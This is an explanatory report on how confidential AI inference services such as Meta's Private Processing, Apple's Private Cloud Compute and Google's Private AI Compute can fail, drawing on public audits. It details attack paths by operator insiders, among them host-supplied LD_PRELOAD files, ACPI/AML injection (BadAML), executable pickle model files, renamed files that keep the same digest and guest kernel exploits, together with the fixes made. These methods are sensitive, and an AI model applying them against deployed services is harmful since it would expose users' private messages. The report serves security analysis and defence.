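# How confidential AI deployments fail: unmeasured components, kernel bugs, targeted routing and metadata leaks

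## What does a confidential AI service promise, and what has to hold for the promise to be kept?

A confidential AI service runs an AI model on a company's servers and promises that nobody but the user, not even the company, can read the request or the answer. The most capable models are too large to run on a phone, so the request has to travel to a data centre, and a model can work only on readable text. In an ordinary cloud service, administrators, logging tools and anyone who breaks in can access that text. A confidential service decrypts it only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory neither the rest of the computer nor its operator should be able to read or change.

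Meta, Apple and Google each run a service of this kind. Meta announced Private Processing in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). It powers AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence features that are too demanding to run on the device. Google's Private AI Compute does similar work for phones such as its Pixel.

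Cryptography alone cannot yet fulfill the promise. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) audited Google's system for the security firm NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They judged existing techniques for computing on encrypted data many orders of magnitude too slow to run a modern AI model. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, the hardware has to work on unencrypted data and users have to trust whoever built that hardware.

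In *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper revised in October 2026, Meta says it aims to match the privacy of end-to-end encryption, but concedes that it uses a different technology with different guarantees. End-to-end encryption never gives the operator's servers a key, whereas Private Processing gives one to a machine that Meta owns and relies on the chip, the software and two outside companies to keep Meta's staff away from it. Meta also states an exception for web search. If the user has it switched on and the model needs current information, the trusted execution environment (TEE) sends a search query of up to 100 characters in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine without the user's identity.

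### The path of a request

Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of an unread group chat. According to *Security and Privacy Assessment*, NCC Group's audit of this feature (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025), the phone gathers the text of the messages and the names of their senders, and adds a random identifier and the phone's locale. This data has to reach a model without revealing to Meta's ordinary servers who is asking or what the messages contain.

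The phone first logs in to Meta's Anonymous Credential Service and collects an anonymous credential, a token that proves a client is entitled to use the AI service without identifying it. Meta knows who collects each token, but a cryptographic blinding step should prevent it from recognising the token when the phone uses it. Meta caps how many tokens each client can collect per day and how many times each token can be used, so it can limit traffic without tracking anyone.

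The phone then sends the request through a third-party relay, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP). The relay can see the phone's network address but can't read the encrypted request. It removes the address and forwards the request to the operator's gateway. Fastly, a content-delivery company, runs the relay for Meta and also distributes the public key that phones use to encrypt their requests to the gateway.

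Meta's gateway opens this outer layer of encryption, checks the token and picks a machine to serve the request based on region, cluster and load. It cannot open the second layer of encryption underneath. Nobody at Meta should be able to send a particular person's request to a particular machine, because the service is meant to provide non-targetability, which means that an attacker cannot go after one user's data without attacking the whole system.

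The chosen server has two parts, the host and the guest. Meta's staff control the host, which is the physical server and its hypervisor, the software that starts virtual machines and supplies their devices and files. The guest is a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. Meta builds its CVMs on SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors. The processor encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. It also keeps a table of which memory page belongs to which guest, so that the hypervisor cannot swap or move pages undetected.

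When a guest starts, a security processor on the chip computes a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of what the host loaded into the TEE. This measurement, the launch digest, covers the guest's firmware, its kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's command line and a small initial file system. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system. Software in the main file system checks the application containers, models and prompts that the host supplies later.

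The phone now opens a session with the guest over TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. The guest generates a fresh key pair and requests an attestation, a signed statement from the chip that a genuine TEE is running software with a given measurement. The chip signs with its VCEK, a key that belongs to one AMD chip at one patch level. The statement includes a hash of the guest's new public key, which ties the session to that guest. Meta's gateway and anyone else between the phone and the guest lack the matching private key. Meta calls this combination RA-TLS, for remote attestation over TLS.

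Before it sends any messages, the phone checks the measurement against a transparency log, a public, append-only record of the measurements of approved software. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare keeps Meta's log and signs each entry, and the phone verifies the signature. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending the messages.

If the checks succeed, the messages travel to a CVM that runs the orchestrator, a program that coordinates the models. The orchestrator opens its own attested sessions to other CVMs, each with an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) in a confidential mode, where a language model writes the summary. In the version that NCC Group audited, another model in a separate CVM checked the summary against Meta's standards. The phone verifies the orchestrator directly but relies on it to verify the GPU machines.

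The answer comes back encrypted, through the relay or WhatsApp's chat servers. Meta designed the service to keep nothing afterwards. The orchestrator has no access to a database, and the model server discards its cache with each request. Once the gateway has picked a machine, however, some features bypass the relay and send their traffic directly to that machine over Meta's network, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. In that case, Meta relies on choosing the downstream connections at random, strictly limiting retries and setting a minimum size for the pool of machines.

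### What the phone has to take on trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the promise to hold. In Meta's service, it includes the AMD processor and its firmware, the GPU, the guest's kernel and the orchestrator. It excludes the hypervisor, which the design treats as hostile. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, reduces the demands on the TCB to two: it must be impossible to extract secrets from any AMD processor to which a phone may connect, and the code on those processors must keep user data private.

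The design also depends on Fastly and Cloudflare not colluding with Meta. Bakos Lang and colleagues pointed out that both have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users. On this view, the ultimate deterrent to collusion is the damage to the companies' reputations if someone found out.

### The attacker may work for the operator

A confidential AI service has to withstand its own operator's staff, whereas most security designs assume the attacker is outside the company. The attackers Meta names are malicious or compromised insiders, suppliers with access to parts of the infrastructure, and users who target other users. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's engineers and contractors can, between them, change source code, control the build and release systems, administer the hosts and enter the data centres. The auditors therefore assumed an attacker who can reroute traffic inside Meta's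 network, commit malicious code, give a guest virtual machine the wrong time, or run programs beside a user's workload to collect timing data. An outsider who steals the right employee's credentials gains many of the same powers.

An insider in this model can even build a malicious CVM image and submit its measurement to the transparency log, which does not prevent this. Meta's principle is that an attempt to weaken the protection must either make the system refuse the data or leave a public trace. Part of the promise is therefore that attacks can be detected, which depends on how closely outsiders examine the published software.

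Hess and colleagues exclude several attacks from the threat model, including an attacker who compromises an app store to give some users a doctored WhatsApp, collusion between insiders and Fastly or Cloudflare, and a flaw that a hardware vendor plants in its own product. They also exclude specialised physical attacks on the processors in Meta's data centres, such as fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it misbehave. This boundary is a little awkward, because an insider with lasting physical access to the servers was in scope but the most advanced uses of that access were not. AMD also excludes certain side channels from what SEV-SNP protects against. A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing or message size, that reveals protected information.

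Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the system, assumes a stronger attacker, one with physical access to a server and enough skill to defeat some of its hardware protection and extract data during processing. To defend against this, Apple guards the supply chain with component imaging and tamper switches, and designs the system to prevent such an attacker from choosing whose data to extract.

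### Apple's five requirements, and how the systems differ

In the same post Apple set five requirements for PCC:

1. Stateless computation. The service uses personal data only to answer the request. Nobody else can see the data, even during processing, and nothing remains afterwards, in logs or anywhere else.
2. Enforceable guarantees. Technical means enforce the protections, so it must be possible to constrain and analyse every component on which they depend. A load balancer that decrypts traffic, for example, cannot be one of them.
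3. No privileged runtime access. Staff have no interface that would let them bypass the protections, even during a severe outage, and cannot add one to a running machine.
4. Non-targetability. An attacker cannot go after specific users without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system, which is likely to attract notice.
5. Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers can check the software against the company's promises, and can confirm that the software in production is the software they checked.

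These are a fair standard for judging the other systems too. Meta's list of principles includes four of them under nearly the same names. The list has no separate heading for privileged access, but Meta disables remote logins and consoles on its production CVMs.

The systems achieve these aims in different ways. PCC originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips and operating system. Attestation there covers all code on the server, rather than just one virtual machine on someone else's host. The phone encrypts each request directly to a small subset of servers whose measurements match the log, so one compromised server could decrypt only a small share of requests.

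In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where the hardware is more like Meta's. It consists of Intel processors with TDX (Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP), NVIDIA GPUs (Blackwell generation, according to Google Cloud) and Google's Titan security chip. Unlike Meta's approach, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts the host's software as part of the TCB and applies the same publication requirement to it. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

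Google's Private AI Compute, as it stood in November 2025, required more trust in the operator. The phone encrypts data to a Google key that comes with the phone's software. Google's internal key store lets a server use that key only after another internal system, Borg Prime, has checked the server's attestation. The model runs on Google's own chips. Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still decide to expose user data. They considered some such power unavoidable, since whoever designs the hardware could always build in a way to extract the data.

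### Where the promise can fail

An unmeasured input can make an attestation misleading. The host supplies the guest with configuration, hardware descriptions and various files. If the measurement omits one of these and the guest does not check it, an insider can use it to change what the guest does without changing the launch digest. The phone then receives a valid attestation and sends its messages to a machine under the attacker's influence. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) warns that every unmeasured input can become such a vulnerability. A similar failure occurs when the phone accepts an attestation that is genuine but out of date, or one from a chip with known flaws.

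An attacker who exploits a bug in the approved kernel can take control of the guest inside the CVM even though every check the phone made was correct, because a measurement identifies the code but doesn't show whether it is sound. Each of Meta's CVMs serves many users, so the harm would extend beyond one conversation.

Targeted routing attacks the steps before the session begins: the credential, the relay and the gateway's choice of machine. It does not expose readable messages by itself. An insider who has broken into one machine would normally obtain only the requests that happened to be routed there, which is of little use against a particular victim. If the insider can also recognise the victim's token or encryption key at the gateway and send the victim's requests to that machine, breaking into one machine is enough. Non-targetability therefore limits the damage if the TEE fails, and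 a routing flaw removes that protection.

Metadata can leak at every link, even when every machine works as intended. Encryption hides what a request contains, but not when it left the phone, roughly where it came from or how long it is. The guest also exports logs and performance figures, which engineers need to keep the service running. All this information can shrink the anonymity set, the group of users who could have sent a given request, and can also hint at the request's content.

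### The public audits

Much of the public evidence on these failures comes from three audits, each of which the operator commissioned.

| Audit | Review period | Effort | Findings | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits on Meta (Hess and colleagues) | February 2025, with fix reviews in April and May | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days for fixes | 28 (8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational) | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved |
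| NCC Group on Meta (Bakos Lang and colleagues) | First half of 2025 | 115 person-days | 21 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| NCC Group on Google (Anderson and colleagues) | April to September 2025 | 100 person-days, 15 of them for the public summary | 11 (3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational) | All listed as reported, with Google working on fixes |

Trail of Bits had the deepest access to running machines. Its six consultants worked with source code and deployed hosts and guests, started guests under modified hypervisors, and repeatedly sent malformed input to the interfaces between host and guest. They did not test physical tampering or physical side channels. They also left out protections that Meta had only proposed at the time, including log filtering and application containers. The third-party parts they left out were Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's monitor, and the firmware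 and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA.

The eight findings that Meta left unresolved all had low or informational severity. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the audit's table lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. One concerned the link between an attestation and Meta's machines, and the other concerned whether outsiders could rebuild the CVM images from source.

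NCC Group's team mostly read Meta's source code, with some testing in development environments. It excluded the services and key management of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA, and the many software libraries Meta's code depends on, and did not consider supply-chain attacks in depth. NCC Group rated its three most notable findings as medium risk and Trail of Bits rated eight findings on the same system as high severity, but the firms use different scales. NCC Group includes the difficulty of an attack in a single risk score, while Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately. For example, both firms found that the phone failed to check the chip's patch level against AMD's certificate. Trail of Bits rated this high in both severity and difficulty, and NCC Group did not count it among its most notable findings. Both firms examined code that Meta was still changing, so neither audit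 certifies the service as it runs today.

The most consequential gap is in the Google audit, which excluded the phone apps and the confidential computing platform based on AMD SEV-SNP, where unmeasured inputs and kernel bugs would arise. The absence of these flaws from Google's list of 11 is therefore no evidence that its machines are free of them. For some other claims, the auditors relied on Google's word or on demonstrations over a shared screen because they lacked the permissions to check for themselves.

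## What can enter a confidential machine without being measured?

Unmeasured inputs are hard to avoid because a server needs more than its approved software to run. The host also supplies settings, certificates, a description of the hardware, the AI model and its prompts, and most of these reach the guest after the chip computes the launch digest. Hess and colleagues found several flaws in how Meta's service handled these inputs. One flaw involving hardware descriptions affects CVMs far beyond Meta.

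### Building the launch digest

A guest starts with its firmware, a small program that prepares the machine and loads the kernel. The host places the firmware in the guest's memory, together with a hash of the kernel, a hash of the initial file system and a hash of the kernel's command line. The chip's security processor then hashes the contents of these memory pages along with metadata about each page, as Meta explains in its white paper. The result is the launch digest. In simplified form, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining values end to end:

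launch digest = H( firmware ‖ H(kernel) ‖ H(initial file system) ‖ H(command line) )

Changing a single character in any of the four changes the digest. The firmware then receives the actual kernel, initial file system and command line from the host. It hashes each one, compares the result with the hash in measured memory, and starts the kernel only if they match.

The page metadata matters because the same contents can behave differently when arranged in a different order. AMD (2021) acknowledged research on its older SEV technology that exploited "permutation-agnostic" attestation, in which reordering the measured contents doesn't change the measurement.

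From here on, each layer checks the next. The initial file system verifies the main file system, which contains a package loader that loads the application containers and an attestation agent that assembles the evidence for the phone. On machines with a GPU, the guest also compares the GPU's attestation with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they differ. The host delivers these reference values, but the guest's code specifies which firmware versions it will accept.

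Containers, models and prompts are not part of the launch digest. For each one, the attestation agent attaches a proof from the transparency log, and the chip signs a hash of the whole bundle. The phone has to check these proofs as well as the digest.

Each comparison must be complete, because no later layer can make up for an incomplete one. Hess and colleagues imagine doctored firmware that compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash. An attacker could then generate malicious initial file systems until one matched, which would take about four billion attempts on average. That is feasible on ordinary computers, but matching all 32 bytes is not.

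### Two machines with the same digest

Suppose a host starts two guests from the same firmware, kernel, initial file system and command line. The approved software reads a settings file from a disk that the host attaches.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | 7c41… | 7c41… |
| Settings file on the host's disk | debug = off | debug = on |
| What happens to a user's messages | They stay in the guest's memory | The guest writes them to a log that the host can read |

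The digests match because the chip finished hashing before either guest opened its file. Both machines can produce a genuine attestation, and the phone finds the digest in the log in both cases, so it sends the messages to either machine.

The weakness is in the approved code, which reads an outside file and acts on its contents. A careful reviewer could find this behavior in the published software, but the attestation would still not show which file a particular machine had read. Every user request is also unmeasured, so reading outside data is not a flaw in itself. The danger depends on how much control the software gives to whoever wrote the data.

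### A settings file that could load foreign code

Meta's guests had a flaw of this kind in early 2025, which Hess and colleagues list as TOB-WAPI-13. The host attached a disk image containing configuration files, certificates and transparency proofs. At start-up, the guest copied a predefined set of files from the image into its own file system, although the image was neither measured nor validated. One of these files set environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. The variables were meant for a service that sends monitoring data out of the guest.

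On Linux, an environment variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library before its own code runs. In the auditors' scenario, an engineer with access to the host sets this variable in the file and puts a malicious library on the same disk, disguised as a transparency proof so that the guest copies it. The service then runs the library with full administrative rights before the main server starts. The library replaces the main server with a backdoored version that sends users' data out through the logs, while the attestation remains valid. Guests with GPUs had the same flaw in a different service. The auditors rated the finding high severity and medium difficulty.

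Meta fixed the problem before launch. The guest now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Without a slash, a value can no longer give the path to a library elsewhere in the file system. The guest also checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD, according to Trail of Bits. For the long term, Hess and colleagues advised Meta to stop putting outside data into environment variables and use configuration files instead. This is sound advice, because an environment variable can affect the system's loader and libraries as well as the program meant to read it.

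The copying was also faulty (TOB-WAPI-14). The list of files to copy contained a wildcard for transparency proofs, and the script passed the matching names to a copying program one per line. A Linux file name may contain a line break, so the program could treat one specially named file as two and put the second in a location not on the list.

An attacker could reach only the top-level directory this way, because the wildcard matched file names but not folder names. Hess and colleagues therefore rated the flaw as informational. But if a developer had carelessly added a wildcard for a folder, the flaw would have been serious, because an attacker could have overwritten the guest's command shell. The script also followed symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An attacker could have used one to copy a private encryption key somewhere that might have exposed it in the logs.

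Meta fixed this flaw too. The script now first copies the files to a temporary directory and ignores unsafe links. It separates file names with a null character, which no file name can contain, and Meta removed the wildcards from the list. An attacker on the host can still change the contents of a listed file but can no longer add extra files. Apple's PCC also had a path-handling flaw, covered later with logs and telemetry.

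### Hardware tables that contain programs

An operating system needs a description of the machine it runs on. On most servers and virtual machines, the firmware provides this description as a set of tables, following a standard called ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface). Some tables are plain lists, while others contain small programs in ACPI Machine Language (AML), which the kernel runs when it sets up a device or responds to certain events. An AML program can read and write physical memory, since setting up real hardware often means writing to a particular address.

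In a virtual machine, the hypervisor writes these tables, so a hostile hypervisor can supply its own program and the guest's kernel will run it. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the program runs inside the guest, where the memory is readable. The launch digest doesn't cover the tables, because they arrive during boot through a configuration channel and are not part of the memory that the chip measured.

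Hess and colleagues tried this on one of Meta's guests (TOB-WAPI-17). They created a table for a nonexistent device, with a start-up routine that wrote a marker value to a chosen address, and passed the table to the guest through the hypervisor. They then found the marker in the guest's memory. An attacker could use the same ability to read messages or keys, or to run malicious code in the guest. The auditors rated this finding, too, high severity and medium difficulty.

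By then, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues had already presented the attack at the security conference Black Hat Europe, in *AML Injection Attacks on Confidential VMs* (2024). They published the full paper as *BadAML* (2025). BadAML exploits a standard that nearly all CVMs share, whereas many earlier attacks worked only on a particular processor or operating system. The team demonstrated it on both Linux and Windows. In the Linux version, the AML program altered the first script in the initial file system after the chip had measured it and before the kernel ran it. The altered script opened a command line with full control of the guest.

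*Reproducing and mitigating BadAML* (Meyer, 2026) points out gaps in these demonstrations. The researchers rented their CVMs from cloud companies and did not control the hosts, so they had to load the hostile table from inside the guest, through a Linux feature for replacing ACPI tables. This proved what AML can do once it is loaded but did not test whether the host could deliver it. They also left the initial file system uncompressed and relied on memory addresses they had looked up in advance.

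Meyer works on Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product that runs cloud applications in CVMs. The Contrast team controlled its own hosts, so it could carry out the whole attack. Its AML program entered through the hypervisor, searched the guest's memory for a target file and overwrote the file's first few bytes.

Finding the file was the hardest part. Its address changed with the platform, the amount of memory and even small edits to the guest image, and Linux stops AML loops after about 30 seconds. The team planted a 16-megabyte file with a repeating pattern so the program could search in large steps. An attacker would not have that help, but one who owns the host has plenty of time to study the image, and the experiment showed that a host can write to memory that the hardware is supposed to protect. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914* (2026) lists the flaw in Contrast with a severity of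 8.4 out of 10. Meyer expects the attack to apply to most CVM products.

Meta's fix was to include the expected hash of the ACPI table in the launch digest. Its guests now use a custom version of stage0, a minimal boot program from Google's Project Oak, which hashes the table it receives from the hypervisor and checks the result against the expected hash. If the hypervisor changes only the table, this check fails. If it also changes the expected hash, the launch digest no longer matches the transparency log and the phone won't connect.

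Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved. The log now makes the hash of each table public, but a hash doesn't show what the table does, so they recommended that Meta also publish the tables and the commands that generate them.

Meta is well placed to use this fix because it runs its own servers and can decide in advance what hardware each kind of guest will have. Contrast has to run on many configurations, and the tables vary with memory, processors and devices, so its team would have needed a long list of approved hashes that would have been hard to audit. The team decided against that, and also against sending the full tables to the client for inspection, because the client would have needed software to interpret them.

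It chose a sandbox, the defence that Takekoshi's team had proposed. AML programs still run, but the kernel lets them access only unencrypted memory. The guest keeps its code and data in encrypted pages and uses unencrypted ones to communicate with devices, so a legitimate AML program should not need the encrypted pages. Takekoshi and colleagues tested the sandbox on 18 cloud configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, with Linux and Windows guests on AMD and Intel processors. It stopped the attack, and legitimate AML programs accessed only unencrypted memory. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but such accesses are few and happen mostly at boot.

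In Contrast's version, a blocked read returns zero and a blocked write has no effect. The team now runs its own attack as an automatic test of the defence. The team maintains the sandbox as its own modification of the Linux kernel, so every other product would have to repeat that work. Foing's *ACPI* proposed a similar guard for the standard Linux kernel in 2026. His version reports an error when it blocks an access, and blocks any access to a page whose status it cannot determine.

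A sandboxed AML program can still change unencrypted memory, but the host can do that anyway. The sandbox does not stop the host from describing the hardware falsely. For example, the host can announce devices that do not exist, and the drivers the guest loads for them may have bugs.

### Model files that could run as code

Meta recorded hashes of its model files in the transparency log, but because of their format, files logged as data could run as programs inside the TEE (TOB-WAPI-15). At the time of the audit, the guests used PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to load models from files in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include arbitrary code, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file.

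Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which an engineer hides code in a model to send out user data. The malicious model's hash would appear in the public log, which ought to deter an insider, but Meta keeps its models private and shows their contents only to reviewers under a non-disclosure agreement. Those reviewers might also miss the code. Hess and colleagues refer to recent attacks that disguised harmful code in model files and made it run only under certain conditions. They rated the finding as informational and the attack as difficult.

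PyTorch has a mode that loads only a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but Meta's production system did not use it. Meta instead moved to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The auditors marked the finding as resolved because the unsafe loading function no longer ran in production. Meta's October 2026 design uses safetensors, a file format that stores the weights without executable instructions. An insider could still train a model to behave badly, but loading that model should no longer give the insider control of the guest.

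### A digest that left out file names

Meta stores each private artifact, such as a model or a set of prompts, as a folder of files. To compute the folder's digest, Meta hashed the contents of each file, sorted these hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the resulting sequence. It did not hash the names themselves (TOB-WAPI-19).

Hess and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a folder of two prompts, one for summarising long conversations and one for short ones. Suppose reviewers examine one version of the folder, and an insider gives the guest a different version.

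| | Folder that reviewers examined | Folder that the guest receives |
|---|---|---|
| First file by name | `summarize_long_conversations.json`, containing LONG PROMPT | `ignored.json`, containing LONG PROMPT |
| Second file by name | `summarize_short_conversations.json`, containing SHORT PROMPT | `summarize_long_conversations.json`, containing SHORT PROMPT |
| Digest | H( H(LONG PROMPT) ‖ H(SHORT PROMPT) ) | H( H(LONG PROMPT) ‖ H(SHORT PROMPT) ) |

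The digests are identical, but the guest now uses the short prompt for long conversations. Swapping the contents of the two original files would have reversed the order of the inner hashes and changed the digest, so the insider has to rename the files in a way that keeps them in the same alphabetical order.

The auditors describe a more dangerous use of the flaw than misplacing a prompt, which may do little harm. An engineer adds a file with a malicious payload to a folder of genuine model files. The service appears never to read this file, so reviewers pay it little attention. When the guest starts, the engineer supplies the folder with its files renamed, and the guest loads the payload as a model. If the model files are in pickle format, the payload could then take over the guest.

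The audit is inconsistent about whether Meta fixed TOB-WAPI-19. The executive summary lists it among three findings that Meta resolved, while the detailed entry, the fix-review table and the detailed fix results in Appendix F all list it as unresolved. According to the summary's own totals, Meta resolved only one of the four low-severity findings, and the fix review identifies that one as a different finding. TOB-WAPI-19 was therefore still open when Trail of Bits published the audit in August 2025.

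Meta answered that private artifacts cannot bring unmeasured code into the guest. It also said that code review and access controls make the attack less feasible while it considers longer-term measures. The switch away from pickle files supports the first claim and removes the worst outcome, but an insider could still rearrange prompts. This could matter more now that the service can search the web, because a prompt may influence the search queries the model writes, which leave the TEE in plain text. However, the insider could only use text already in the folder, which reviewers would have had a chance to see.

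Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta pack each folder into a single archive, which preserves the names and structure, and hash the archive. They also advised including each package's purpose in the digest, so that nobody could use the package for something else. In the October 2026 design, prompts and models have separate namespaces, or categories, in the transparency log. This should prevent the guest from accepting a package of prompts as a model, but it does not protect the names of files within a package.

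### What each remedy costs and misses

Trail of Bits advises developers to measure every piece of data that a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. It is better to remove inputs that the service doesn't need, because developers then have no check to get wrong. Meta, for example, has removed network interfaces from its guest VMs and routes all traffic through a small number of controlled channels to the host.

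Some inputs are too useful to remove. Turning off ACPI would stop BadAML completely, but Meyer warns that the guest could then no longer rely on it to shut down and would fail to recognise multiple processors and many devices. Developers can restore some of these functions by building fixed tables into the firmware, but the guest still could not use hardware that the host assigns dynamically.

Measurement works best for inputs that are the same on every machine and rarely change. Each new version needs a new log entry, and each variation adds another value for clients to accept. A measurement identifies a file but doesn't show that it is safe, so somebody also has to examine the file.

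#### Virtual TPMs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) extends measurement to things that arrive during boot. It is a security component that records hashes in registers which software can add to but cannot freely overwrite. Each addition combines the old value with the new input:

new value = H( old value ‖ H(input) )

The final value therefore depends on every input and their order. A virtual TPM does the same in software, and has to run where the host cannot tamper with it. COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source project for AMD processors, runs a virtual TPM inside the CVM at a higher privilege level than the guest's kernel. AMD recommended this approach when it learned of the ACPI flaw in Meta's service. Intel's TDX has its own measurement registers, and its guest firmware could already record ACPI tables in them before the researchers presented BadAML.

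A TPM only records measurements, so the guest may still run a hostile table. The protection depends on a client that compares the register with an approved value and refuses to connect if they differ. A phone that checks only the launch digest gets no protection from the TPM. The virtual TPM also becomes part of the TCB, so bugs in it can weaken the protection. In July 2026 Meyer judged that COCONUT-SVSM was not ready for production and that cloud providers generally did not offer it. Meta's custom boot program does not depend on a virtual TPM, and it rejects a wrong table before the kernel can run it.

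#### Package loaders

Meta keeps its application containers, models and prompts out of the guest image and releases them separately. Its package loader handles them in the following steps:

1. Before the guest starts, the host puts each package in a shared folder, with a manifest that lists its expected hash and a proof from the transparency log.
2. The loader copies the package into the guest.
3. It hashes the copy and compares the result with the manifest and the proof.
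4. If they match, the guest starts the software or loads the data, and the attestation agent includes the proof in every attestation.

The loader has to copy the file before it checks anything. If it hashed the file in the shared folder and then read it again to run it, the host could swap the file between the two reads. For a similar reason, Meta loads the application container only once, at boot, and has to restart the guest to change it. The running application therefore cannot become different from the one in the attestation.

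This arrangement lets Meta update the operating system and the application independently, and lets researchers focus on whichever part has changed, but it complicates the phone's task. Meta's white paper lists twelve namespaces in the log, ranging from guest images to a list of trending topics, and the client's policy has to specify which proofs it requires. Any artifact the policy omits would be effectively unmeasured.

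A failed check must also stop the guest from starting. In the version that Hess and colleagues first examined, the check on private artifacts could fail silently. Meta then made the main service depend on that check, and tests confirmed that the service would not start without it.

#### Validation

Some inputs change while the guest is running, so the launch digest cannot include them. For example, the guest needs a current list of withdrawn software, which Meta publishes every three hours. Meta therefore gives each guest two channels for files from the host. One carries files that never need an update and closes before the first user request, while the other stays open for files that need updates. A program in the guest validates each file before copying it into the guest's memory.

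Validation preserves flexibility and adds little overhead, but it works only if the developers have thought of every harmful value. The Contrast team tried to validate ACPI tables. Its prototype allowed AML to access only the memory regions found in normal tables, and blocked commands that load further tables. The rules became complicated and needed constant upkeep, and the hypervisor's table-loading mechanism could still rewrite a table after the check, so the team gave up on the idea. Trail of Bits believes that testing with deliberately hostile inputs would have exposed many of the flaws in Meta's system, which suggests that developers should test validation code with such inputs as well as normal ones.

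Meta does not claim to have found every such input. It acknowledges in its threat model that any interface between the hypervisor and the guest could let an attacker influence the guest, including by changing files while they load. To limit this risk, Meta reduces and cleans the inputs, hardens the guest's software and monitors its hosts for signs of tampering. The monitoring may catch a single dishonest engineer, but it offers users little protection against Meta itself, because Meta runs it.

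## What can a kernel bug do in a confidential machine?

A CVM whose inputs all match the transparency log can still contain a bug that lets an attacker take it over. Such a bug is most dangerous in the kernel, which controls the machine's memory, devices and programs. A confidential AI server runs one kernel on the host and another in the guest, and the consequences of a bug depend on which kernel has it.

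### The host's kernel and the guest's kernel

The design assumes that the host is hostile, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the host's kernel should find guest memory encrypted. The attacker does gain control of everything the host supplies to the guest, including files, hardware tables, devices and interrupts. An outsider who exploits such a bug is therefore in much the same position as a dishonest administrator.

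The guest's kernel is part of the TCB. It handles unencrypted messages and controls which memory pages stay encrypted and which the guest shares with the host. An attacker who takes over the kernel can read the requests of everyone the CVM is serving and copy them to a shared page for an accomplice on the host. The phone gets no warning because the launch digest stays the same.

The attacker can also obtain new, false attestations. The chip signs the proofs that the guest submits for the application containers without checking them. Hess and colleagues pointed out that an application that breaks out of its container into the CVM could submit false container measurements and then run code that nobody published. They called this a significant change from the design they had audited. Because the application is packaged separately, the phone relies on the guest's kernel to report correctly which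 application is running.

### An attack that starts with a request

Anyone who can use the service can send it hostile input. To take over the guest this way, an attacker needs a flaw in the software that processes requests that gives them control of it, and then a kernel bug that gives them root, the account with full power over the machine.

vLLM, the model server that Meta uses, had a suitable flaw, which its developers fixed in early 2026 (CVE-2026-22778). When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems place data at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict where to find it, and the leak reduced the number of guesses from about four billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with a memory error in a media-decoding library and run code on the server. Meta lists media among the things Private Processing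 may handle, but it has also stripped vLLM of dependencies it does not need, so its servers may never have contained the faulty decoder.

An attacker who gets this far controls the program that answers requests, which is serious even without a kernel bug. Hess and colleagues warned that a container does not stop a compromised application from interfering with its own operation or with the answers it gives to other users. A kernel bug can then give the attacker root in the guest, which is enough to read other programs' memory, take the keys that protect users' sessions and bypass the filters that limit what leaves in the logs. The filters matter because an attacker from outside Meta needs a way to get the stolen data out of the guest, and there are few.

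A Meta insider has a shorter route to the model server because the orchestrator verifies the GPU machines, but the machines do not check who is connecting to them. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an insider who temporarily replaces the orchestrator with a rogue client, exploits a model server and then puts the real orchestrator back. The orchestrator would then send users' data to the compromised machine without detecting the attack. Because the model server keeps no state between requests, a rogue request can affect later users only if it exploits a flaw in the server.

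The same audit found two weaknesses that would have helped such an attacker. One was that the main service ran as root inside its environment, so a successful exploit would have given the attacker full privileges there. Meta placed the service in a Linux container, which the auditors accepted as a suitable alternative to an unprivileged account.

The guest also stored the private key for its attested sessions unencrypted, so anyone who broke into the CVM could copy the key and impersonate the service. NCC Group recommended moving the key to a separate, more privileged layer such as COCONUT-SVSM. Meta accepted the risk instead, arguing that the key exists only in memory and for a short time. The guest now generates a new key pair for each session, so a stolen key is of little use later, but an attacker who stays in the guest can take each new key.

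### Devices under the host's control

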